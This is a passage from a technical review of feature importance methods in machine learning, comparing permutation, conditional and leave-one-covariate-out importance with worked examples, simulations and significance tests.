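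Two case studies on real data gave mixed results. For a sparse linear model of mortgage applicants' debt-to-income ratios, all four methods had correlations of about 0.94 with the true importances. For a sparse logistic model of credit risk, the random shuffles had slightly higher correlations (0.998 or more) than the other methods (0.997 or less). For a logistic model that used all 20 features, the correlation was 0.875 for the rank shift, 0.900 for the row shift and 0.773 for ten random shuffles.

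The rank shift also changes what the method estimates. A random shuffle makes the new value independent of the old one, but the rank shift always replaces low values with higher ones and high values with lower ones. In Example A, if half of the sample has x1 = 0, the shift turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, so the loss rises by 0.5 instead of 0.25. In Example B, the importance of X1 becomes about 2.65 instead of 2. Dorador rescales the importances to add up to one, which removes the inflation only if it is the same for every feature. But the shift doubles the importance of a fair coin and adds only a third to that of a Gaussian feature, so in a model that uses both, the coin's share would be too large. The simulations could not show this, because the features within each scenario all had the same type of distribution.

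Dorador's theorem allows for such a bias. Under the theorem, the fixed permutation has a smaller mean squared error than B random shuffles only when its squared error is below the squared bias of the random method plus its variance divided by B. As B grows, the variance term disappears, and the method with less bias has the smaller error. An analyst who wants reproducible numbers can get them more simply by fixing the random seed or using the all-pairs estimate.

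### Rows that do not occur

Shuffling one of two related columns creates impossible or very unusual records. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. In the gamma-ray data described in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), the density of a light image is the logarithm of its size divided by the product of its width and length, so shuffling any of these four features alone produces records that contradict the formula.

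The model has to extrapolate to such rows, and the training data provide no evidence that its predictions there are accurate. To see how much this can matter, suppose that X2 in Example B is an exact copy of X1. The three models in the table then give the same prediction for every row that can occur, so they have the same loss, and no amount of data could show which is better.

| Model | Original loss | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 | Importance when both move together |
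|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | σ² | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | σ² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3x1 − 2x2 | σ² | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The separate importances of x1 and x2 differ between models only because the models make different predictions when x1 and x2 are unequal, which never happens in the data. Shuffling the two columns as a block keeps each pair intact and gives an importance of 2 for every model.

### The experiments of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou

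Hooker and colleagues separate two effects of correlation between features. First, shuffling treats each feature as if it could vary independently of the others, which may or may not suit the analyst's question. This effect is present even when the true function is known. Second, a flexible model that has to learn the function from data makes its largest errors where data are scarce, and shuffling moves many test points into those regions. Their experiments concern the second effect.

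They simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a linear outcome with a little noise. The first five coefficients were 1, and the other five were 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All features were independent except X1 and X2, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 simulations, they drew 2,000 rows and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then ranked the features by permutation importance.

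The formula for linear models gives the correct importances. A uniform feature has variance 1/12, so each feature with coefficient 1 should have an importance of about 0.167, and X9, with coefficient 1.2, should have 0.24. Neither value depends on the correlation. With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still ranked them correctly, but the forest and the neural network placed X1 and X2 above the other features with coefficient 1, and often above X9.

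In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of X1 and X2 to 0.8, so that their correct average rank, counting up from the least important, was 4. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000 rows. At low correlations, the inflation disappeared as the sample grew. At high correlations, more data reduced the inflation, but the average rank never fell below 5.

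To find the cause, they fitted forests to two features with a correlation of 0.9, where the outcome was X1 plus noise. The 200 training points lay close to the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points filled the whole square. If shuffling changes x2 to 0.9 in a real row at (0.1, 0.1), the true outcome is still about 0.1. But no training rows lie near (0.1, 0.9), so each tree averages outcomes from somewhere along the diagonal. Trees that separated the rows by x1 predict about 0.1, while trees that separated them by x2, which worked nearly as well on the training data, predict about 0.9. The forest averages these predictions and misses the true value, so X2 looks important although it has no effect on the outcome.

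Neural networks erred differently. Networks fitted to different samples of the same kind disagreed more with one another the farther the inputs were from the diagonal. This variation changes the predictions when a feature's value changes, which also raises the feature's apparent importance.

Hooker and colleagues then predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high on the forest's built-in permutation importance but low when they shuffled temperature and trained a new forest. An analyst choosing features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later predictions worse. Procedures that repeatedly delete the least important feature carry the same risk, because they can keep two correlated features and delete stronger ones.

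The first version of Hooker and Mentch's (2019) paper was titled *Please Stop Permuting Features*. The final version still advises against shuffling a feature and reusing the original model when features are dependent. It recommends drawing new values for the feature that fit the other features, or training a new model, and ideally doing both. Each remedy requires at least one additional model, hence the subtitle's claim that there is no free variable importance.

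### How much the problem depends on the model

Later evidence suggests that the amount by which correlation distorts permutation importance varies widely between models. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with ten features. At a correlation of 0.9, shuffling inflated the importance of X1 and X2 for their random forest, but the values for their neural network stayed close to those for independent features. The network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forest. A network that has learned a linear function almost perfectly may also extrapolate well to combinations of feature values that are missing from the training data.

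They still count the network's values as wrong because they define a feature's true importance as its importance when it is redrawn given the others, which is only 0.033 for X1 and X2. This combines the two effects that Hooker and colleagues separate. An importance of 0.167 is the correct result of shuffling a feature in a correctly learned function. Whether 0.033 is a better answer depends on whether the analyst wants to exclude information that the two features share.

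Borgonovo and colleagues' clearest example of harmful extrapolation uses house prices in 506 districts around Boston. A linear regression with products of features explained about 92% of the variance in test data, more than their neural network or random forest did. Yet shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the regression's squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the shuffled predictions were far worse than guessing the average price for every district. When they restricted the shuffling to more plausible values, the feature's importance fell to 0.72 and it no longer ranked first.

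The forest's importances changed much less. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price outside their range, whereas a product of two features has no such limit. A simple check is to plot the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. A long new tail shows that the importance comes from extreme predictions. The check would not detect the errors of the forests in the earlier simulations, whose predictions were wrong but within the usual range.

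### The auditor's reply

Someone auditing a fixed model may want to know how it behaves on unusual inputs. Hooker and colleagues accept that such a "model audit" has a different aim from their own, which is to learn about the relationship behind the data. Dorador goes further and argues that the criticism of permutation methods is undeserved. In his view, a fixed model cannot compensate for a shuffled feature by using the others, so measuring the model's direct reliance on that feature requires ignoring correlations, which he calls "not a bug, but a feature".

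The argument is partly right. The importances of 18 and 8 correctly describe the model 3x1 − 2x2, and they reveal a real weakness. If one of the two columns came from a faulty sensor, the model's predictions would be badly wrong, while a fault in x2 would not affect the model that uses only x1. Shuffling simulates this kind of fault, because a broken sensor or a typing error can produce a value unrelated to the rest of the record.

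But an auditor who holds the model fixed must still choose which inputs to test it on, because redrawing a feature to fit the others also leaves the model unchanged. If the auditor wants to know how a lender's model treats actual applicants, the model's behaviour on applicants who could not exist is irrelevant, and a large importance that comes only from them would be misleading. Dorador's simulations don't address this objection because they combined mild correlations with linear and logistic models, whereas Hooker and colleagues found the problem in flexible models with strongly correlated features.

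Dorador also offers auditors a second measure, "systemic" importance, that accounts for correlation. When it changes a feature, it also moves each sufficiently correlated feature by the correlation times the size of the change. In Example B, shuffling X2 also moves x1 by 0.6 times the change in x2. The mean squared change in the predictions is 0.72, compared with 2 for X1, so X2 gets about 26% of the total even though the model ignores it. In this example, the altered rows are as realistic as the originals because both features are Gaussian with the same variance. The rule needs features on a common scale because it adds a change in one feature's units to another feature.

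In the mortgage data, whether an applicant was Black had a direct importance of 0.03% and a systemic importance of 1.46% in a linear model that used all the features. In a model that could not use race, its direct importance was zero and its systemic importance was 1.11%. Dorador interprets the 1.11% as hidden reliance on race through features such as credit score. It shows that the model's inputs are correlated with race and affect its predictions, which is a reason to investigate further, but not that the model uses those features because of what they reveal about race. A credit score could have the same coefficient in a population where it was unrelated to race.

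## Redrawing a feature given the others: conditional importance

Conditional importance, like permutation importance, tests a fixed model on altered data, but it replaces the feature with a value that fits the rest of the row. For example, an analyst redraws the weight of a pregnant 30-year-old from the weights of other pregnant women of that age. The new value is plausible, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. That value also contains no information about the outcome beyond what the other features contain.

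Let X̃j be the redrawn value. Given the other features X−j, it has the same distribution as Xj but is independent of both Xj and Y. The conditional importance of feature j is:

E[L(Y, f(X̃j, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Fisher and colleagues define the same comparison by changing their switched loss, so that feature j moves only between people whose other features all match. The average loss over such pairs is e_cond(f), and dividing it by the original loss gives conditional model reliance:

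CMR(f) = e_cond(f) / e_orig(f)

One example is a model that predicts promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. Swapping wealth values only between people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information that wealth provides and age does not.

### From random forests to any model

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) introduced a version of the measure for forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. They found that permutation importance favoured correlated features because trees tend to select those features when they split, and because unrestricted shuffling gives them a further advantage. They proposed shuffling a feature only among similar rows, within cells defined by the forest's own split points on the other features.

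Conditional importance did not completely replace permutation importance. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to the editor, describes high permutation importance for a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one as "not outright wrong", because people can reasonably mean different things by importance. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) found that conditional importance could reverse the bias toward correlated features. When trees chose among three or eight candidate features at each split, strong uncorrelated features received more importance than strong correlated ones, and their values varied widely between simulations. Nicodemus and colleagues object that this pattern doesn't match the model that generated the data.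 But a measure of unique information should give less importance to features that share information, so only the variability is clearly a defect.

Fisher and colleagues point out that Strobl and colleagues did not define the population quantity that their procedure estimates, and that the procedure works only for tree-based models. Conditional model reliance defines such a quantity for any model. In *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Watson and Wright (2019) turned the idea into a significance test, the conditional predictive impact, which works with any learner and loss. The abbreviation "CPI" can refer to either conditional predictive impact or conditional permutation importance.

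### Values in the two examples

In Example A, the coins are independent, so redrawing X1 given X2 is the same as shuffling it. Both features keep their importance of 0.25.

In Example B, redrawing X1 given X2 instead of shuffling it lowers the importance of X1 from 2 to 2(1 − 0.36) = 1.28, which is twice the variance of X1 that X2 leaves unexplained. The conditional model reliance of X1 is 1 + 1.28/σ². The importance of X2 stays at 0 because the model does not use it.

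X2 would have an importance of 0 even in a model that used it. Once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about Y, so a row with a redrawn X2 has the same distribution as a real row, outcome included, and no model's expected loss can change. Ewald and colleagues prove the general result that a nonzero conditional importance implies that the feature is associated with the outcome given all the other features, however strongly the features depend on one another. Correct redrawing would therefore not raise the expected loss of their model with the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, although shuffling did. An importance of 0 is less informative, because a poor model may fail to use a helpful feature.

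### Heavy use, almost no importance

If the correlation in Example B is ρ, the conditional importance of X1 is 2(1 − ρ²). Every row of the table uses the same model, f(x) = x1.

| Correlation | Permutation importance of X1 | Conditional importance of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 |

When the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.99, the conditional importance of X1 is almost zero, even though the model still computes every prediction from X1 alone. X2 nearly determines X1, so a value of X1 redrawn given X2 is close to the original.

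Conditional importance suits someone deciding whether to acquire a measurement in addition to the others. It does not suit an auditor checking whether the model uses X1. If X1 recorded race and X2 were a near-perfect proxy for it, race could have a conditional importance near zero even if a lender's model depended entirely on it. Conditional importance is also unsuitable for an engineer worried about a faulty sensor, because shuffling simulates that fault better.

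If two features are exact copies, redrawing one given the other returns its original value, so both have an importance of 0 in every model. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, attribute this to the definition of conditional importance, not to their estimation method, and recommend removing duplicates before the analysis. Another option is to redraw related features as a group. In Example B, redrawing X1 and X2 together gives an importance of 2 at any correlation, because no other features restrict the draw.

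### A scale between shuffling and redrawing

*Relative Feature Importance* (König et al., 2020) lets the analyst choose a set of variables G to condition on. The analyst redraws Xj from its distribution given only G, and the resulting rise in loss is the relative feature importance of Xj. It equals permutation importance when G is empty and conditional importance when G contains all the other features.

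Adding a third feature, X3, to Example B shows the values in between. X3 has a correlation of 0.5 with X1 and is independent of X2, and the model is still f(x) = x1. The importance of X1 is twice the part of its variance that G leaves unexplained.

| Variables in G | Unexplained variance of X1 | Importance of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| X3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| X2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

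*Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) describes a similar setting for the random forest version, a threshold that moves the measure closer to marginal or conditional importance.

The set G can be chosen to fit a practical question, such as whether a scan adds information to a few cheap blood tests. Fisher and colleagues suggest conditioning only on variables believed to cause the feature. G can also contain variables the model doesn't use. But if G leaves out some of the other features, some unrealistic rows return, because the new value is drawn without using those features. For example, if G contains only X3, the new value of X1 may not fit X2.

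Conditioning on more variables can also mislead. Blesch and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, warn about colliders, variables that both the feature and the outcome influence. Suppose a disease and an unrelated injury both make hospital admission more likely. Among admitted patients, those without the injury are more likely to have the disease, so injury helps to predict disease once admission is known. Injury then has positive conditional importance even though neither injury nor disease affects the other. Leaving admission out of G may not solve this, because a model that uses admission as a feature can predict better by also using injury. The analyst would have to leave admission out of the model too.

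### Ways to draw the replacement

Unlike shuffling, redrawing requires knowledge of how the features are related. The analyst has to estimate the distribution of Xj given the others, usually with a second model called a sampler.

When the other features have few possible values, Fisher and colleagues swap feature j only between rows that match exactly on all the others. They weight the pairs because common combinations produce too many of them. For example, a combination found in 10% of the rows accounts for about 1% of all pairs, while one found in 1% of the rows accounts for about 0.01%. Exact matches hardly ever occur with continuous features.

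The usual alternative is to shuffle residuals:

1. Train a regression that predicts Xj from the other features.
2. Subtract each prediction from the true value to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across the rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row.

In Example B, the prediction for X1 is 0.6 · X2. For a row with x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 2, the prediction is 1.2 and the residual is 0.3. If the row receives a residual of −0.4 from another row, its new x1 is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. This method is correct if the residuals are independent of the other features. It would fail for income and age if incomes vary more among older people, because young people would receive residuals that are too large. A yes-or-no feature needs a different step, such as drawing from the probabilities of a logistic regression, because adding a residual would produce values other than 0 and 1.

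| Sampler | How it works | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Swaps values between rows that agree on the other features | Few discrete features |
| Shuffled residuals | Adds another row's residual to a prediction | Continuous features with a constant spread |
| Gaussian | Draws from a fitted multivariate normal distribution | Continuous, roughly normal features |
| Conditional inference trees | Groups similar rows and draws from the same group | Mixed numeric and categorical features |
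| Adversarial random forest | Estimates the joint distribution with forests | Mixed features, if computing time allows |
| Knockoffs | Creates a synthetic copy of every feature | Mainly continuous features, for testing |

Burk and colleagues offer the last four in xplainfi, and say that R previously had no general implementation of conditional or relative importance that worked with any model. In one demonstration, an adversarial random forest redraws the body mass of three penguins given their other features, including their island. The values change from 3,750, 4,200 and 4,650 grams to 4,298, 3,850 and 3,989. According to Blesch and colleagues, this sampler can switch to a different set G without retraining, whereas knockoffs need refitting.

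Knockoffs satisfy a stricter condition than the other samplers. If an analyst swaps any set of features with their knockoffs, the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs must stay the same. The analyst constructs them without looking at the outcome. This makes them suitable for testing whether an importance is zero, but the size of a nonzero importance depends on how they are constructed. The definition of conditional importance requires the replacement to be independent of the original feature given the others, and a knockoff need not be. In Example B, if Gaussian knockoffs treat both features alike and differ from the originals as much as possible, each has a correlation of 0.2 with its original. These knockoffs give X1 an importance of 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6 instead of 1.28.

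### Staying inside the data

Shuffled residuals can still produce impossible values. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with two strongly correlated features (ρ = 0.95) that are uniform between 0 and 1. When a feature's predicted value is close to 1, adding a positive residual can push the new value above 1. They instead convert each feature's ranks to the values of a standard normal variable, shuffle residuals on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after this conversion.

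They tested the method on Hooker and colleagues' ten-feature simulation, using 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, the estimates from a linear regression and a neural network nearly matched the true conditional importance of 0.033, while those from a random forest varied more. The benchmark values are slightly off, because Borgonovo and colleagues list 0.176 for the three other features with a coefficient of 1. These features are independent of all the others, so their importance should stay at 0.167.

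On the Boston housing data, the choice of sampler mattered far more. In the linear regression, the new method gave land zoning an importance of 0.72, but knockoffs built on the same normal scale gave 54. The importance of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65 with the new method. For the neural network, highway access was about four times as important under shuffling as under the new method. Nobody knows the true conditional distributions in these data, so the experiment can't show which sampler is more accurate. But both samplers are meant to preserve the dependence between features, so a 75-fold difference between them is a reason not to trust either value without further checks.

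### Testing whether the importance is zero

An estimated importance is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher needs a test to decide whether a feature is relevant. The simplest tests use held-out rows and keep the model fixed. For each row, the analyst subtracts the loss with the original value from the loss with the redrawn value. If the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features and the sampler is correct, the two values are interchangeable and the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. A sign test counts the positive differences, and a Wilcoxon test also ranks all the differences by absolute size. Both tests are valid even in small samples.

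Chamma and colleagues explain why the same approach can fail with ordinary shuffling. Suppose that training in Example B produced f(x) = 0.9x1 + 0.1x2, which is close to the best model but slightly wrong. Shuffling X2 raises the expected loss by 2 · 0.1 · 0.6 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.012, although X2 adds no predictive information beyond X1. This increase comes from the error in the model, so more test rows make it easier to detect but don't remove it. With σ² = 1 and 5,000 test rows, the increase is about three standard errors above zero, so a test would probably declare X2 important. Redrawing X2 given X1 leaves the expected loss unchanged.

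In their paper on axioms, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that shuffling and redrawing give zero importance to the same features when the model is the best possible one and the noise meets their assumptions. The reason to use redrawing in a test is therefore that trained models are imperfect.

Chamma and colleagues compared conditional and ordinary shuffling in simulations with neural networks, with a target false positive rate of 5%. Their conditional version shuffled the residuals of a random forest. The first experiment had 300 rows and 100 features in ten blocks, with correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within each block. Five features affected the outcome. Over 100 runs, the conditional test kept to the 5% target at every correlation, while the rate for ordinary shuffling exceeded it as the correlation rose. The two methods ranked the relevant features above the others about equally well.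 The same difference in false positives appeared in a second experiment with 50 features, a correlation of 0.8, five kinds of outcome and between 100 and 1,000 rows.

A third experiment compared nine methods on 1,000 rows. Five reliably controlled false positives, including the conditional test with a neural network, the same test with a random forest, and the knockoff test of Watson and Wright. The original forest method of Strobl and colleagues did so less consistently. The conditional test found most of the relevant features with a neural network but missed many with a random forest, as did the knockoff test. A low false positive rate alone is therefore not enough to recommend a test.

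Chamma and colleagues also predicted personal characteristics and habits for 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. For age, ordinary shuffling marked 66 brain measurements as important, and the conditional test rejected 16 of them. This fits the theory, but no one knows which brain measurements are relevant, so the 16 could include relevant ones that the conditional test missed.

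The xplainfi package includes the conditional predictive impact. In its demonstration, Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with the outcome y = 2x1 + x3 + noise, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8. The table compares their random forest results with the values for the true function, calculated assuming that every feature has variance 1. Burk and colleagues corrected the p-values for testing several features at once.

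| Feature | Permutation, true function | Permutation, forest | Conditional, true function | Conditional, forest with knockoffs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 | 6.67 | 2.88 | 3.06 | < 0.001 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.152 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| x3 | 2 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.87 | < 0.001 |
| x4 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |

Shuffling gives x2 a small but visible importance because the forest uses it as a partial substitute for x1. With knockoffs, that importance nearly disappears and is not significant. Correcting for multiple tests matters more when there are many features. Without the correction, testing 50 irrelevant features at a 5% threshold would give two or three false positives on average.

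*Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) notes that prediction-based tests usually examine a weaker hypothesis than full conditional independence, because they detect only effects that change the loss.

### A dispute about p-values, and a test without held-out data

Chamma and colleagues divide the average importance by its standard deviation and get a p-value from the normal distribution. They prove that this is valid in large samples under certain conditions. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, dispute this and list the method as having no guarantee. As a model improves, it relies less on an irrelevant feature, so the loss differences and their variance shrink towards zero, and the usual argument for normality fails. The method can work well in practice, as the simulations of Chamma and colleagues show, but the sign and Wilcoxon tests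 are safer because they don't rely on the argument for normality.

These tests need held-out rows, which is costly in small studies. On its training rows, a model has already adapted to the original values, so redrawing even an irrelevant feature tends to raise the loss. Semi-knockoffs avoid this by never using the original value in the comparison:

1. Train one regression that predicts Xj from the other features, and another that also uses the outcome Y.
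2. Make two replacements for Xj by shuffling each regression's residuals separately.
3. Compute the model's loss on each row with each replacement.
4. Compare the two sets of losses with a Wilcoxon test.

If Xj and Y are independent given the other features, both replacements have the same distribution. Otherwise, the replacement that uses Y is usually closer to the original and gives a lower loss.

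The main simulation used 300 rows and 50 features, a quarter of which affected the outcome, and was repeated 50 times. Gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, explained 91% of the variance when it trained on all the rows and 88.6% when some were held out. Semi-knockoffs controlled false positives and found more relevant features than the holdout randomisation test, which redraws a feature many times on held-out rows. With a neural network, holding out rows barely affected the fit (96.3%, against 96.5% with all the rows), and the holdout test did no worse than semi-knockoffs. The advantage of semi-knockoffs therefore depends on how much the model's fit worsens when it trains on fewer rows.

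The exact guarantee for semi-knockoffs assumes that both regressions are known. For estimated regressions, the authors prove that the two loss distributions converge as the sample grows, but they only conjecture that the signs of the differences behave as the test requires.

### When the sampler is wrong

A poor sampler changes the importance even if the model is perfect. In Example B, correct draws of X1 vary around 0.6 · X2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If a sampler uses the right centre but a standard deviation of s, the importance becomes 0.64 + s². Draws that are too narrow (s = 0.4) give 0.80 instead of 1.28, and draws that are too wide (s = 1.2) give 2.08. A sampler that ignores X2 gives 2, the permutation importance.

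Irrelevant features are partly protected from false positives, a property Reyero Lobo and colleagues call double robustness. *Semi-knockoffs* proves a version in which the error in the loss is roughly the sampler's error multiplied by the model's sensitivity to the feature. If the model ignores X2, even a very poor sampler gives X2 an importance of 0. If the sampler is correct, X2 has an expected importance of 0 even when the model wrongly uses it. False positives become likely when both are wrong, as with the model 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and a sampler that ignores the correlation. Relevant features have no such protection, so the size of their importance always depends on the sampler.

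Several checks can expose a bad sampler:

- **Compare the columns.** The redrawn feature should have the same distribution as the original and the same relationships with the other features. The analyst can also train a classifier to tell real rows from redrawn ones. If it does clearly better than chance on new rows, the sampler has missed something.
- **Plot the predictions.** Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions before and after redrawing. In the housing data, shuffling the zoning feature produced a long tail of extreme predictions, which their sampler removed.
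- **Add a feature that is known to be irrelevant.** In a breast cancer data set, the authors of *Semi-knockoffs* added an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones but no additional information about the outcome. The share of runs in which a test marks such a feature as important estimates its false positive rate.
- **Change the sampler.** If two reasonable samplers give very different values, the importance reflects the choice of sampler as much as the model.

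Chamma and colleagues also tune the depth of the trees in the forest that predicts Xj, and found that proper tuning was enough to give well-calibrated p-values. If the trees are too deep, the forest can overfit the feature's values, which makes the residuals too small and the redrawn values too similar to the originals.

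## Training again without the feature: LOCO

Redrawing a feature works only if the analyst has a good model of how the features are related. LOCO doesn't need one. The analyst deletes the feature, trains again and lets the learner make the best of the features that remain:

1. Split the data into training rows and test rows.
2. Train a model f on the training rows with all the features.
3. Delete feature j and train a second model, f−j, with the same learner on the same rows.
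4. Subtract the average loss of f on the test rows from that of f−j.

In the population, this difference is:

LOCO(j) = E[L(Y, f−j(X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The test rows are necessary because extra features tend to improve the fit to the training rows. In least squares, for example, adding a column never worsens the fit to the training data, even if the column contains random numbers. Both models predict only for real rows, so LOCO avoids the impossible records that shuffling creates.

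Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed the name LOCO and used absolute error as the loss. Analysts can also remove a group of features at once. Burk and colleagues describe the reverse procedure, leave-one-covariate-in, which trains a model on a single feature and compares it with a model that has no features. In Example B, this procedure gives X2 its marginal importance of 0.36, while LOCO gives it 0.

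### Algorithm reliance

Fisher and colleagues object that LOCO, because it is computed from two models, doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature. They call it algorithm reliance because the two models share only the model-fitting algorithm.

If the correlation in Example B is 0.99, the learner can replace x1 with 0.99 · x2, and the squared error rises by only 0.02. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the full model barely uses X1. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also derives that correlation lowers LOCO but leaves the importance from shuffling unchanged. It does not recommend one measure over the other.

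Conversely, LOCO can be nonzero for a feature that the full model ignores. Many learners use random numbers in training, so two runs can produce different models even on the same columns.

de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, consider retraining an advantage. Suppose a model predicts as well as possible but also uses a feature that plays no part in the process that generated the data. They argue that changing the feature's values while keeping the model must raise the loss, whereas a retrained model can reach the original loss without the feature. They conclude that only retraining is guaranteed to give such features zero importance.

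Ordinary shuffling can raise the expected loss for a feature that adds no information about the outcome, but correct redrawing doesn't. Retraining has the practical advantage that the analyst doesn't have to estimate how the feature depends on the others.

de Marchi and colleagues also warn that a model may ignore race because other features, such as where people live, stand in for it, which could hide racial bias in the data. LOCO might not reveal the bias either. If the other features predict race well, deleting race hardly changes the loss.

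### Why redrawing gives twice the value

For the best possible models under squared error, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that conditional importance is twice LOCO. With m for the best prediction from all the features and m−j for the best one without feature j, the comparison of losses equals a comparison of predictions:

LOCO(j) = E[(m(X) − m−j(X−j))²]

Without feature j, the best prediction is the average of m(X) over the values that Xj can take given the other features, so m−j(X−j) = E[m(X) | X−j]. The expected squared distance from a conditional average is a conditional variance:

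LOCO(j) = E[Var(m(X) | X−j)]

This is the unnormalised total Sobol' index, meaning that it has not been divided by the total variance.

For conditional importance, let m(X̃) be the prediction after redrawing Xj. The error Y − m(X) averages to zero whatever the original and redrawn values are, so the cross term vanishes and the rise in loss is E[(m(X) − m(X̃))²]. Given X−j, the two predictions are independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so:

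conditional importance(j) = 2 · E[Var(m(X) | X−j)]

The factor of two arises because LOCO replaces m(X) with its conditional average, while redrawing replaces it with a random value that varies around that average. An analyst can reduce this extra variation by redrawing the feature k times and averaging the k predictions before computing the loss. The rise in loss is then (1 + 1/k) times the Sobol' index. In Example B it is 1.28 for one draw, 0.80 for four and close to 0.64 for a hundred. With a good sampler, an analyst can therefore estimate LOCO's target without retraining.

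The formula for LOCO should use the variance of m(X), not of Y. Reyero Lobo and colleagues define the index with the variance of Y, but the two versions are equal only when the outcome has no noise. In Example B, the variance of m(X) = X1 given X2 is 0.64, while the variance of Y given X2 is 0.64 + σ².

In Example A, m(X) = X1 · X2. When X2 = 0, the product is always 0 and has no variance. When X2 = 1, the product equals X1, a fair coin with variance 0.25. The average is 0.125, half of the conditional importance of 0.25. Other losses do not give this ratio:

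| Loss in Example A | LOCO of X1 | Conditional importance of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0/1 loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy, in bits | 0.5 | Infinite |

Without X1, the best model under squared error or cross-entropy predicts 0.5 when X2 = 1. Under 0/1 loss, it must predict a label and is wrong half of the time in these cases. The original model only predicts probabilities of 0 or 1, so a single wrong prediction after redrawing X1 makes its cross-entropy infinite. The retrained model's cross-entropy stays finite because it predicts 0.5 when X2 doesn't determine the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that LOCO under cross-entropy is the conditional mutual information between the feature and the outcome given the other features, which is the information about the outcome that the feature adds to the others.

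### When fitted models break the equality

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state that for LOCO to approach its population value, both fitted models must converge to the best possible predictions for their own sets of features. Suppose a learner in Example B shrinks every coefficient to half its best value. The fitted models are then 0.5x1 with both features and 0.3x2 without X1. LOCO is 0.48 and conditional importance is 0.64, so the ratio of conditional importance to LOCO is 1.33 instead of 2.

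Conditional importance can be twice LOCO even when both values are wrong. The best linear model in Example A can't represent the interaction between the coins, so its LOCO is 0.0625 and its conditional importance is 0.125, each half the correct value.

The second model can also differ from the first by more than the deleted feature. Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell (2016), in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, point out that a learner that selects features may select a very different set after the analyst removes one. The change in loss then includes the effect of these substitutions, and it can be negative if the deletion causes the learner to avoid a poor selection.

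With a finite sample, useless features tend to have slightly negative LOCO values because the learner has to estimate their coefficients. In Example B with σ² = 1 and 100 training rows, including X2 in a least-squares regression raises the expected test loss by about 0.01. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging several runs would make useless features look important.

Some learners have a larger bias than others. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear outcome with a coefficient of 5 for the feature of interest and −2 for each of 20 others. They used a version of LOCO that should recover the squared coefficient, 25, however correlated the features are. With standard random forests, the estimates were too low, and the bias grew as the features became more correlated. Three software packages had the same problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore fit a linear regression first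 and train the forest on its residuals.

A simulation by Hooker and colleagues with ten features suggests that the methods can still agree despite these problems, at least in how they rank features. The simulation compared LOCO with conditional importance and two hybrids, which shuffle or redraw the feature and then train a new model. The hybrids make the feature useless without changing the number of columns. All four methods ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, for forests, neural networks and linear models, and lowered the importance of the two correlated features. The evidence is limited to ten data sets of 200 rows for each setting, and the researchers knew the exact distribution from which to redraw the feature.

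### The cost of retraining

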